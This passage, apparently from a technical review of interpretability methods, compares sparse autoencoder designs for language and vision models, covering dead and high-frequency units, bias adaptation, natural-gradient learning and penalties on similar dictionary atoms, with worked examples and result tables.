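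Penalising similarity has its largest effect in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026), which presents XSEC, a model that detects threats such as malware and phishing sites. XSEC learns masks that each select a few input features, and its penalty is the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of masks. Without this penalty, the model collapsed to predicting a single class. On the phishing data, every mask became all zeros, which minimises the losses that make masks sparse and binary. The penalty makes that solution harder to reach because shrinking two identical masks leaves their cosine similarity at 1.

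XSEC's penalty has a drawback when there are few features. The phishing data have 38 features and the model learns 20 masks, so masks with no features in common would average fewer than two features each. But Shreekumar and colleagues give a combination of links and images as an example of a useful pattern, and other patterns may well include one of those features too.

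## Sparse autoencoders for language models: keeping units from going silent

Similarity penalties compare concepts that are already in use, but many units in a large sparse autoencoder may never be used. An autoencoder for a language model has thousands or millions of units, and the standard ways of making it sparse limit how many are active on each token without requiring that any particular unit ever be active.

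### L1 and TopK

With x for the language model's activation vector, x̂ for its reconstruction and z_i for the output of unit i, the L1 method minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty on activity. Because the penalty grows with the size of each output, it reduces the number of active units and also lowers the outputs of those that stay active, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose x is 3 times a single atom of length 1. If the matching unit outputs z, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the unit outputs 2.5 instead of 3, and it outputs 0 for a concept present in an amount below 0.5.

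A model can also halve the penalty without becoming sparser or changing its reconstruction, by halving every output and doubling the length of every atom. Researchers prevent this by fixing the atoms' lengths or by multiplying each z_i in the penalty by the length of its atom. Neither change removes the shrinkage. To address it, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into one part that selects the active units and another that sets their amounts, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first.

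TopK avoids the penalty altogether:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − m) + e)

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so training can minimise reconstruction error alone, without a penalty on activity that would shrink the remaining values. BatchTopK instead keeps the b·k largest values across a batch of b inputs, which lets some inputs use more units than others. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. It is usually trained with an L0 penalty, which counts the active units regardless of how large their outputs are.

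### How units die and how researchers revive them

Whenever a unit fires under L1, the penalty pushes its output down, and the reconstruction error pushes it up if the unit's atom helps to rebuild the input. Early in training, most atoms match nothing in particular, so the downward push can outweigh the upward one. Once the unit is off on every input, neither push acts on it, so it stays off. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, list dead units among the consequences of this shrinkage.

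TopK does not push activations down, but a unit outside the top k gets no update from that input. The selected units keep improving, which makes it harder for the others to replace them.

Resampling is the more drastic of the two usual repairs. At intervals during training, it gives each silent unit a new direction, taken from what the autoencoder currently fails to reconstruct. For example, if the input is (3, 1, 0) and the reconstruction is (3, 0, 0), the remaining error is (0, 1, 0), and a silent unit pointed in that direction could help correct that error. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a JumpReLU autoencoder and, for the first 80% of training, resampled every 2,500 updates any unit that had not fired for 1,000 updates.

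The other repair adds an auxiliary loss that trains dead units on the same error more gradually:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖r − r̂‖², where r = x − x̂

Here r̂ is a reconstruction of the error r from only dead units, typically those with the largest values before selection. In the example, a dead unit with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) would turn towards (0, 1, 0) over many updates. If it is then chosen in the ordinary selection, it is no longer dead.

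Neither repair sets a firing rate or checks that the revived unit represents a concept. If the remaining error is mostly noise, the unit can easily die again. In Vafaii and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK autoencoders with an auxiliary loss still averaged 1,672 dead units out of 16,384. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also train smaller nested subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, averaged 5,159.

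### A penalty on units that fire too often

Many autoencoders also contain units that fire on more than 10% of tokens and have no apparent meaning. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that an L0 penalty does not prevent this. The penalty depends only on the average number of active units per token, which over a batch equals the sum of the units' firing rates. It is therefore the same for ten units that each fire on 5% of tokens as for one that fires on 41% and nine that each fire on 1%, since both sum to 0.5. TopK does not prevent the problem either, because fixing k fixes the sum.

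Their remedy adds a term proportional to the average squared firing rate. Leaving out constants, the new penalty is

Σ_i (f_i + f_i²/f₀)

where f_i is the firing rate of unit i in the batch and f₀ is the rate at which the squared term becomes as large as the first. With f₀ = 0.1, the ten equal units now cost 0.75 and the unequal ones cost 2.19. The first term has a purpose too. Smith and colleagues point out that a penalty on squared rates alone, for a given average rate, minimises the variance of the rates. It would therefore pull the rare units up towards the average as well as pulling the frequent ones down.

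They tested the penalty on autoencoders with about 131,000 units, trained on a middle layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed almost all the high-frequency units and left the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the L0 penalty at the same sparsity, but compared well with TopK and gated autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues scored each unit's interpretability by having a language model write an explanation of the unit and then use it to predict how strongly the unit would respond to new passages. A plain average of the scores over all units showed no clear pattern. They argue that such an average can mislead, because an autoencoder could devote most of its units to particular pairs of words, which are easy to explain, and leave a few unexplainable units to do the rest of the reconstruction. They therefore weighted each unit's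 score by its firing rate. On this measure, the new penalty tended to beat the L0 penalty, although gated autoencoders did best when few units were active per token.

The improvement may be partly an illusion, as the researchers acknowledge. The penalty can break one frequent unit into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. With f₀ = 0.1, a unit that fires on 40% of tokens incurs a penalty of 2.0, while four units that divide the same tokens evenly incur a combined 0.8. The split lowers the penalty whether or not the four units mean anything. Smith and colleagues also did not test the new autoencoders on practical tasks, and they were unsure whether frequent units should be removed at all.

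### Some frequent units carry real information

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether dense units, which are active frequently, come from the language model or from the way the autoencoder learns. The researchers took activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense units' directions, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense units. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense units did not have this effect. The dense units therefore reflect something in the activations. Training for longer also did not reduce their number.

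However, an individual dense unit is not necessarily the right description of what is there. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same dense part of the space but divide it into different units.

Most dense units also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. One explanation is that each pair represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative. A unit's output can't fall below zero, so the autoencoder needs one unit for each sign. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) offers a different explanation for the pairs it found in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model. The unit that fired less often in each pair always looked uninterpretable, and the paper conjectures that it cancels mistaken activations of the other. This would require both units to fire on the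 same tokens. The workshop paper reports that its pairs never do, which favours the first explanation in the models it studied.

Some dense units have a clear function. In GPT-2 small, the most frequent unit fired on about 40% of tokens, with increasing strength towards the end of the text, and the next fired on about 35%, mostly near the beginning. Position is relevant to every token, so a unit that tracks it can be expected to fire often. In Gemma, a unit that fired on 16% of tokens affected the model's predictions for words beginning with "r". Of the 100 tokens whose predictions it affected most, 98 began with that letter.

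Other dense units serve a function in the language model without being concepts in the usual sense. One group, which makes up 40% of the dense units in that layer, lies in a part of the space that has little direct effect on the next word. People find these units hard to interpret from the text that activates them. Removing one of them changed how evenly the model spread its predictions over possible next words.

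Another group of units seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite units separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed Gemma's activations towards one unit or the other and asked a second language model which unit's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53–80% when they came from other passages. Such a unit may be important to how the model works, but an explanation can't give it one fixed label.

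A limit on firing rates would restrict two units equally if they fired equally often, even if one clearly represented position and nobody could interpret the other.

### Group Bias Adaptation

Chen and colleagues control firing rates without a penalty. In their method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), each unit computes

y = w·(x − m) + b

and fires when y is above 0. The bias b, a constant for each unit, plays the part of a concept detector's threshold with the sign reversed, so lowering it makes the unit fire less often. Ordinary training adjusts everything except the biases, using only the reconstruction error. A separate rule adjusts the biases.

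The method first divides the units into equal groups and gives each group k a ceiling p_k. The first ceiling is fairly high, such as 0.1, and each later one is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is a half, the ceilings are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The aim is to have units suited both to common concepts like "cat" and to rare ones like "marmoset". Training then repeats the following steps:

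1. Scale each input to length 1, compute every unit's y, and update the weights to reduce the reconstruction error.
2. For each unit, keep track of its firing rate and of r, its largest value of y so far (or 0 if it has not fired).
3. After 50 updates, lower the bias of every unit whose firing rate is above its group's ceiling. The new bias is b − γ₋·r, but never below −1.
4. Raise the bias of every unit whose firing rate is below one in a million. The new bias is b + γ₊·r̄, but never above 0, where r̄ is the average of r over the units in the group that did fire.
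5. Clear the records and start again.

The table shows one adjustment for three invented units in the group with a ceiling of 0.1. Both γ₋ and γ₊ are 0.05, and the average r̄ is 0.30.

| Firing rate | Largest y | Old bias | Change | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.05 × 0.40 | −0.22 |
| 2% | 0.25 | −0.30 | None | −0.30 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.50 | +0.05 × 0.30 | −0.485 |

The first unit stops firing on inputs where y was between 0 and 0.02. A single reduction can't silence it, because its strongest input still has y = 0.38. The third unit has no positive y from which to calculate a step, so it uses its group's average.

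The rule treats p_k as a ceiling, although Chen and colleagues call it a target. It doesn't adjust the bias of a unit whose firing rate is between one in a million and that ceiling, so it leaves the second unit alone even though that unit fires far less than 10% of the time. UIBE's floor of about 0.18% was more than a thousand times higher than one in a million, so GBA puts much less pressure on rare concepts, though it still puts some. A unit for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would be silent in most 50-update periods, and its bias would keep rising until the unit fired on something else.

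Limiting the bias to between −1 and 0 also matters. If a concept is more common than the highest ceiling, its unit always fires too often, so its bias keeps falling. Without the lower limit, this would eventually silence the unit. Chen and colleagues observed several units that instead went on firing above their ceilings. The upper limit keeps revived units reasonably selective, since a unit with a bias of 0 fires on roughly half of all inputs.

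### What the recovery theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method finds every true feature. They assume that each activation vector is a sum

x = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_n v_n

in which v₁ to v_n are the features' directions in a space of d dimensions. The amounts h_i are never negative, and no more than a small fixed number of them are above zero for any one input. The theorem also needs the following conditions:

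- The entries of the directions are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.
- Two features seldom appear together. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature is far below 1/√n.
- No feature is much rarer than the most common one, and each is reasonably strong in enough of the inputs that contain it.
- The units' firing rate p is above 1/n, but below d/n and a second limit that is at most about 1/√n.
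- The number of units is at least about n·(1/p)^(1/h²), where h measures the strength of the weakest feature.

Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, every feature has a unit whose direction is almost parallel to it within a number of training steps that does not grow with n.

If each input contains three equally strong features, h² is 1/3, and with p = 1% the formula requires a million units per feature. In simulations, about three per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a simplification in the proof, which treats the units as learning independently. In real training, once a unit has learned a feature, the reconstruction contains that feature, so the other units are pushed less strongly to learn it too.

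The proof also leaves out most of what is distinctive about GBA. It covers one group, in which every unit has the same fixed bias, so it doesn't address raising and lowering biases or reviving dead units. A fixed bias is enough to fix the firing rate here because the values of y stay close to a normal distribution throughout the proof. The theorem also requires features to be about equally common, which excludes the situation for which Chen and colleagues introduced the groups.

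The evidence for using several groups comes instead from a simulation in which half of the 384 features were rarer than the others. With one group, the method recovered sharply fewer of the rare features once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest. With several groups, it still found a good share of them when they were less than 0.1 times as common. Using several groups gave no clear advantage when the features differed in strength rather than frequency.

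Another simulation supports the condition on features that appear together. It used 256 features, for which 1/√n is 6.25%, and recovery collapsed as the overlap approached that value. Real concepts such as "wheel" and "tyre" overlap far more than this.

### GBA on Qwen2.5-1.5B

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and autoencoders with about 66,000 units trained on 100 million tokens of computer code or Wikipedia text. The ten groups had ceilings from 0.1 down to 0.001, each about 0.6 times the previous one.

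At the same average number of active units, GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than L1. It also consistently beat a version with a single group, which is the best evidence on a real language model that different ceilings help. But good reconstruction is weak evidence that the units are real concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

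The ceilings alone do not determine how many units are active, so a user cannot directly set that number to, say, exactly 50. If every unit fired at its ceiling, about 1,600 would be active on each token. GBA's reconstruction error on code was similar to TopK's with k = 300, which suggests that the actual number was nearer 300 and that most units stayed well below their ceilings.

Chen and colleagues describe the method as nearly free of tuning. Results changed little once there were at least ten groups and the highest ceiling was large enough. However, setting the highest ceiling to 0.05 made reconstruction worse. They recommend a value between 0.1 and 0.5, which is a wide range, but users still have to choose a value within it.

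They also trained each autoencoder from three random starting points and counted how many units had a close match in both other runs. They compared only the units with the highest peak activations or the most distinctive peaks, taking either the top 0.3% (about 200 of 66,000 units) or the top 0.05% (about 33).

| Selection of units | Most consistent | Second | Least consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
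| Highest activation, top 0.05% | GBA | L1 | TopK |
| The other three selections | L1 | GBA | TopK |

GBA improves on TopK, but the older L1 method was more consistent in three of the four comparisons. We can infer little from this result about the remaining 99.7% of units, which include most of the rare ones that a floor is supposed to protect. Reconstruction, sparsity and consistency also do not measure whether a person could recognise what the units detect. Chen and colleagues illustrate one unit that a person could recognise, which fires just before the word "class" in computer code.

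### Why a live unit can still miss a rare feature

A unit for a rare feature learns slowly even if it never dies, because its atom improves only on the inputs where it fires. Vafaii and colleagues calculate how slowly in a simplified case where the autoencoder is given the set of features present in each input. If a feature is present in a share ρ of inputs, ordinary gradient descent reduces the error in its atom at a rate proportional to ρ. The atom for a feature present in 0.05% of inputs therefore takes 800 times as long to learn as the atom for one present in 40%. Adam, the optimiser that most sparse autoencoders use, narrows the gap by rescaling the updates, but in a similarly simplified analysis the slowest direction still takes at least 28 times as long as the fastest.

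BeFOND uses a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's predictions rather than the numbers in the dictionary. For a single feature, this divides the update by ρ, so that rare and common atoms are learned at the same speed. The proof requires the activity expected under the model's prior to match the activity inferred from the inputs, which holds only approximately in practice.

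BeFOND also has no encoder. It infers which units are active iteratively, and units with overlapping atoms compete. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. When it is unclear whether the roof is wet, each explanation has a probability of 29%. If the roof turns out to be wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, although the lawn has not changed. An ordinary encoder computes each unit from one fixed weighted sum of the input, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that it cannot exactly reproduce this kind of reasoning when atoms overlap.

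### Forced firing and the rarest quarter

Vafaii and colleagues compared methods on artificial data with 16,384 known features, whose frequencies ranged from 0.05% to 40%. Each autoencoder had 16,384 units, one per feature, so to find every feature it had to learn the rare ones too.

They also tested improved versions of three standard methods, adding resampling to JumpReLU and Matryoshka and a rule called MinFire to BatchTopK. In each batch, MinFire first keeps every unit's strongest positive activation, then fills the remaining places with the largest of the other activations, as BatchTopK normally does. It resembles Makhzani and Frey's winner-take-all rule but guarantees each unit only one activation per batch, and only if the unit has a positive one.

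In the table, "direction match" is the average similarity between learned and true directions. "Rare F1" measures how accurately units detect the least common quarter of the features. Figures for the improved versions come from a single run, and the others are averages over three runs. Matching pursuit is an older method that chooses each input's atoms one at a time.

| Method | Direction match | Rare F1 | Dead units |
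|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.65 | 0.524 | 149 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK with MinFire | 0.81 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU with resampling | 0.86 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka with resampling | 0.84 | 0.846 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.952 | 0.3 |

With MinFire, BatchTopK's score on rare features nearly doubled and its number of dead units fell by 70%. Some of this improvement may have other causes, because the MinFire version also allowed 45 active units per input instead of 35 and lowered the learning rate towards the end of training. The versions with resampling had similar extra changes.

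Keeping units alive is not enough to recover features well. BatchTopK with MinFire and Matryoshka with resampling had almost the same number of dead units, but their scores on rare features were 0.585 and 0.846. The L1 autoencoder had fewer dead units than either, but the lowest score of the three. Vafaii and colleagues draw the same conclusion from matching pursuit, which had two dead units but recovered the features less well than BeFOND.

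One possible reason is that MinFire required each unit to fire on at least about 0.1% of the 1,024 inputs in a batch, twice the frequency of the rarest features. A feature with a frequency of 0.05% is missing from about 60% of such batches. In those batches, a unit that had learned this feature would have to fire on something else if it had any positive activation, and the update would pull its atom away from the feature. MinFire also reserved up to 36% of the batch's places, which left fewer for inputs that contain many features.

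The rule therefore helps a silent unit start learning but can interfere once the unit has found something rare. Vafaii and colleagues switched MinFire off for the last 10% of training, which would give units time to become more selective again. They did not report a version that kept it on throughout or switched it off earlier, so the size of this effect is unknown.

BeFOND had by far the best score on rare features, and its learning rule seems to be part of the reason. After 1,000 updates, it scored higher than two versions with ordinary gradients did after 100,000. But Vafaii and colleagues tuned the versions separately, so they also differed in other settings. How a method infers which units are active also appears to matter a great deal, since matching pursuit scored 0.824 without dividing updates by frequency.

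Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so rare ones can't be scored in the same way. Vafaii and colleagues instead measured how well the single best unit in Gemma 2 2B's autoencoders detects each labelled concept. With about 524,000 units and 50 million training tokens, BeFOND reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. With five units per concept, BeFOND led the best alternative by only 0.3 percentage points.

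BeFOND's advantage was larger in a test of changing one attribute of something the model represents without changing the others, where it scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

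## Near-duplicate directions in large dictionaries: OrtSAE and the co-active similarity penalty

An autoencoder with no dead units can still waste much of its dictionary on atoms that point almost the same way. UIBE prevented this by keeping its directions at right angles, but it never had more directions than dimensions. BotCL and ConRAT penalised concepts that resembled each other, but learned at most a few dozen. A language-model dictionary may have tens of thousands of atoms, far more than the activations have dimensions.

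### How far apart the atoms can be

Perpendicular directions each need a dimension of their own, so a space with m dimensions has room for at most m of them. If there are p atoms and p is larger than m, the average squared cosine between two atoms is at least

(p − m) / (m(p − 1))

For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 0.25, which corresponds to angles of 60 or 120 degrees. The minimum is much smaller in a large space, such as the activations of Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. For 65,536 atoms in that space, the formula gives 0.0004, the squared cosine of an 88.8-degree angle. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly requires its atoms to be only approximately orthogonal. Near-duplicates therefore come from the way autoencoders learn, not from a lack of space.

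### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several atoms share one concept. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models the simplest case. A small autoencoder has one unit with direction d, and a larger one replaces it with several units that all have direction d but fire on different inputs. Detectors R and S in the first section behaved this way, firing on different wheels. Such a split changes neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty.

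Limiting the number of active units too strictly may encourage splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tracked how well autoencoders of different sizes detect words that begin with "a". As the dictionary grew, detection first got worse, as would be expected from splitting, and then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers matched the sparsity of the smaller autoencoders to that of the largest.

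In feature absorption, a unit for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because a unit for a more specific concept covers them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of "starts with S" and "short". Suppose the language model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1), so that the word "short" produces the activation (1, 1). Two units with these directions would both fire with strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. But if the "short" unit's direction turns to (0.71, 0.71), that unit can reconstruct the activation by itself with an output of 1.41. The penalty falls to 1.41, and one unit fires instead of two. The "starts with S" unit now fires on "snake" and "silver" but not on "short", so its label is wrong, and a list of its strongest examples would not reveal the error.

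The paper reproduced absorption with four artificial features and four units. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one could fire only alongside another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory. It finds that separate atoms for a general and a specific concept are unstable in an optimal sparse code, and that absorption stabilises them by making the two units fire on different inputs. Longer training with the same objective is therefore unlikely to help.

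### OrtSAE: penalising each atom's nearest neighbour

Absorption leaves a geometric trace. In the example, the cosine between the two atoms rises from 0 to 0.71. The same happens when an autoencoder merges "red" and "square" into a single "red square" atom, a fault called feature composition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore added a penalty on similar atoms to a BatchTopK autoencoder:

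L_orth = average over atoms i of (max_j cos(w_i, w_j))²

Here w_i is the direction of atom i, and j runs over the other atoms in the same chunk. At each training step, the method randomly divides the dictionary into chunks of 8,192 atoms and compares atoms only within a chunk. For 65,536 atoms, this reduces the number of pairs from about 2.1 billion to 268 million. Doubling the dictionary then doubles the number of pairs instead of quadrupling it. Each pair shares a chunk about once in eight steps.

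Taking each atom's nearest neighbour also avoids the dilution that weakened Yeh and colleagues' penalty. Two identical atoms in the same chunk add about 2/65,536 to OrtSAE's penalty, but would add only 2 divided by 4.3 billion to an average over all ordered pairs. The penalty uses the signed cosine, so it ignores atoms that point in opposite directions, such as the dense pairs in the previous section.

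The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with 70 active units per token. "Nearest cosine" is the average similarity between an atom and its closest neighbour. To measure the absorption rate, researchers select the units that best detect a word's first letter and count the cases those units miss (*Tree SAE*, 2026). The composition rate measures how well a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild the atoms from shared parts.

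| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Nearest cosine | Absorption | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.527 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 |

Compared with BatchTopK, OrtSAE more than halved absorption and explained almost as much variance. On Llama 3 8B, it roughly halved absorption, from 0.148 to 0.070. Its atoms are nearly as spread out as possible, since random directions in this space would have a nearest cosine of about 0.09. Matryoshka's nested training led to far less absorption than OrtSAE, even though its atoms were slightly more similar, so similarity between atoms is at most part of the cause. However, Matryoshka reconstructs less accurately.

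The paper's headline figures come from layer 12, where Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption, a drop of 0.17, which implies a rate of about 0.09 for OrtSAE. But their test of different chunk sizes, on the same layer at the same sparsity, gives rates of 0.15 to 0.20, so the actual reduction there may be smaller than reported. The fastest version computes the penalty on every fifth step with 64 small chunks and adds only 4% to training time, but smaller chunks lead to more absorption and more similar atoms. With the usual eight chunks, computing the penalty on every fifth step adds 11%, compared with 15% for Matryoshka.

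The abstract also reports that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features. The researchers counted an atom as unique if its cosine with every atom in the other autoencoder was below 0.2. In the comparison with BatchTopK, 9% of OrtSAE's atoms were unique, against 1.5% of BatchTopK's. An atom that pointed in a random direction would also count as unique, so the figure does not show that the extra atoms are concepts. The composition rate has a similar weakness, because widely separated atoms are harder to rebuild from shared parts whether or not they represent concepts. Absorption is a fairer test because it relies on labels that the penalty doesn't use.

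Interpretability did not clearly improve. When a language model described 1,000 units and predicted their activity, much as in Smith and colleagues' test, its accuracy was similar for OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. No people judged the units. Some individual examples are persuasive, though. One BatchTopK unit fired only on the word "Queen", and its atom was almost exactly a weighted sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty. This would be expected if OrtSAE had repaired absorption, since the general concept has its own atom again.

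OrtSAE pushes atoms apart equally hard however often they fire. This may harm rare concepts, because the reconstruction loss corrects a rare atom only on the few inputs where it fires, while the penalty can move it at any step. *C²R* (2026) makes this criticism and scales its own penalty by how strongly the units are active. It also reports that adding its penalty to OrtSAE improves results.

### A penalty only for atoms that fire together

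Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, developed a narrower penalty while trying to make dictionaries reproducible. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each input, it

1. solves for the non-negative amounts of each atom that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty
2. keeps the atoms with non-zero amounts and solves for those amounts again without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage
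3. updates the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error and a similarity penalty.

Duplicates arise easily in such a method. As with NMF, splitting a coefficient between two identical atoms doesn't change the reconstruction error, and it doesn't change the L1 penalty either. The solver starts from zero and updates identical atoms in the same way, so it splits the coefficient equally and exact copies are always active together.

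For each input i and each active atom j, let s_ij be the cosine between atom j and the most similar other atom active on that input. The penalty is

L_sim = average of (s_ij − μ)² over all i and j with s_ij > μ

where μ is the similarity margin. Suppose μ is 0.5 and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8. If both are active on an input, each is the other's nearest neighbour, and each exceeds the margin by 0.3. The penalty is (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09. If the second atom were (0.28, 0.96), the cosine would be 0.28 and the penalty 0. The penalty would also be 0 for the original pair if no input activated both.

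The average covers only the pairs above the margin, so a single bad pair still gives a loss of 0.09 even in a dictionary of thousands of atoms. In their code, the researchers use a logarithmic version that rises more steeply as two atoms become identical:

−log[1 − ((s − μ)/(1 − μ))²]

A tiny constant, left out here, keeps it finite when s is exactly 1. The table compares the two versions with a margin of 0.5.

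| Cosine | Squared version | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.66 |

The ablation used dictionaries of 12,288 atoms, with about 128 active per input, on CLIP's image encoder and on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Dictionary consistency is the average cosine between matched atoms from different training runs. Coefficient consistency is the correlation between the matched atoms' coefficients across inputs.

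| Network | Similarity penalty | Duplicated atoms | Dictionary consistency | Coefficient consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Off | 5,564 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| CLIP | On | 1 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | Off | 3,191 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | On | 0 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The penalty removed nearly all the duplicates, but it also lowered both kinds of consistency. Choi, Lim and colleagues argue that duplicates inflate the consistency scores, presumably because a direction that every run finds counts once for each copy. When they used a strict threshold to delete duplicates from the unpenalised dictionaries, dictionary consistency fell to 0.78 on CLIP and 0.79 on Pythia. The two versions were then equally consistent on CLIP, and the penalised one was slightly more consistent on Pythia. The penalty therefore frees thousands of atoms with little or no real loss of consistency, but most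 of ConSDL's consistency must come from solving for each input's amounts and refitting them.

The main comparison covered four networks, three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. An atom is usable if it is neither dead nor duplicated. iSAE is a TopK variant that allows negative amounts and discourages different sets of amounts from producing the same reconstruction.

| Method | Dictionary consistency | Coefficient consistency | Usable atoms |
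|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

ConSDL is the only method that scores well on everything, but at the largest dictionary size it takes about ten times as long to train as TopK. Consistency is also only indirect evidence of interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that features without a counterpart in a second run were often quite interpretable.

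ConSDL also did not concentrate labelled concepts into fewer atoms. Using the single best atom to detect each concept, ConSDL scored higher than the other methods on CLIP (0.52, against 0.49 for matching pursuit) and about as well as the leading methods on the other three networks. With the best five atoms, it trailed the leader on all four networks and came second to last on the image network DINOv2. Again, people did not judge the atoms.

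### Concepts that really are close together

Both penalties rest on the assumption that similar directions are a fault. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the concepts in natural data may be highly aligned, and that ordinary autoencoders are biased against finding them. An ordinary encoder scores every atom in one pass, ignoring what the other atoms already explain. Suppose the atoms are A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6), and the input is 2B = (1.6, 1.2). The scores are 1.6 for A and 2 for B. If both atoms are active at those strengths, the reconstruction is (3.2, 1.2), whose first coordinate is twice what it should be. A threshold of 1.7 on A would fix this input but miss smaller amounts of A in other inputs. Nearly perpendicular atoms avoid the problem, so a one-pass encoder favours them whether or not the concepts are perpendicular.

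A matching-pursuit autoencoder, or MP-SAE, chooses atoms one at a time. Starting with the residual r equal to the input (less a learned offset), it repeats two steps:

1. find the atom w with the largest w·r, and record that value as the atom's amount
2. subtract the amount times w from r.

In the example, it picks B with an amount of 2, which leaves no residual for A. After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next choice is unlikely to be a close neighbour of that atom.

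Costa and colleagues measured similarity with the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one atom and a group of r others. On handwritten digits, the atoms in MP-SAE's whole dictionary overlapped more than those in the ordinary autoencoders' dictionaries, but the atoms it used together overlapped less. The same group's *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found this pattern in large image networks too. MP-SAE thus separates co-active atoms by how it selects them, without a penalty.

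However, similar atoms in a dictionary don't prove that the underlying concepts are similar. Choi, Lim and colleagues counted 4,809 duplicates (39%) among MP-SAE's 12,288 atoms on Pythia-160M, and some of this overlap is probably redundancy. MP-SAE's five best atoms detected image concepts better than any other method's but did worst on both language models, so the benefit of allowing similar atoms may depend on the data.

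*From Flat to Hierarchical* is more specific about which concepts should be close. Drawing on earlier work on language models, it proposes that concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while concepts at the same level may overlap. "Poodle" and "terrier" could then point in similar directions, with both at right angles to "dog". The paper tested autoencoders on 20 artificial concepts with this structure: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders turned child atoms towards their parents, which is absorption. Matryoshka kept the levels apart but pushed siblings too far from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered both relationships, and only while siblings were at most moderately similar. The test did not include OrtSAE or ConSDL, and it favours MP-SAE, which was designed for exactly this structure.

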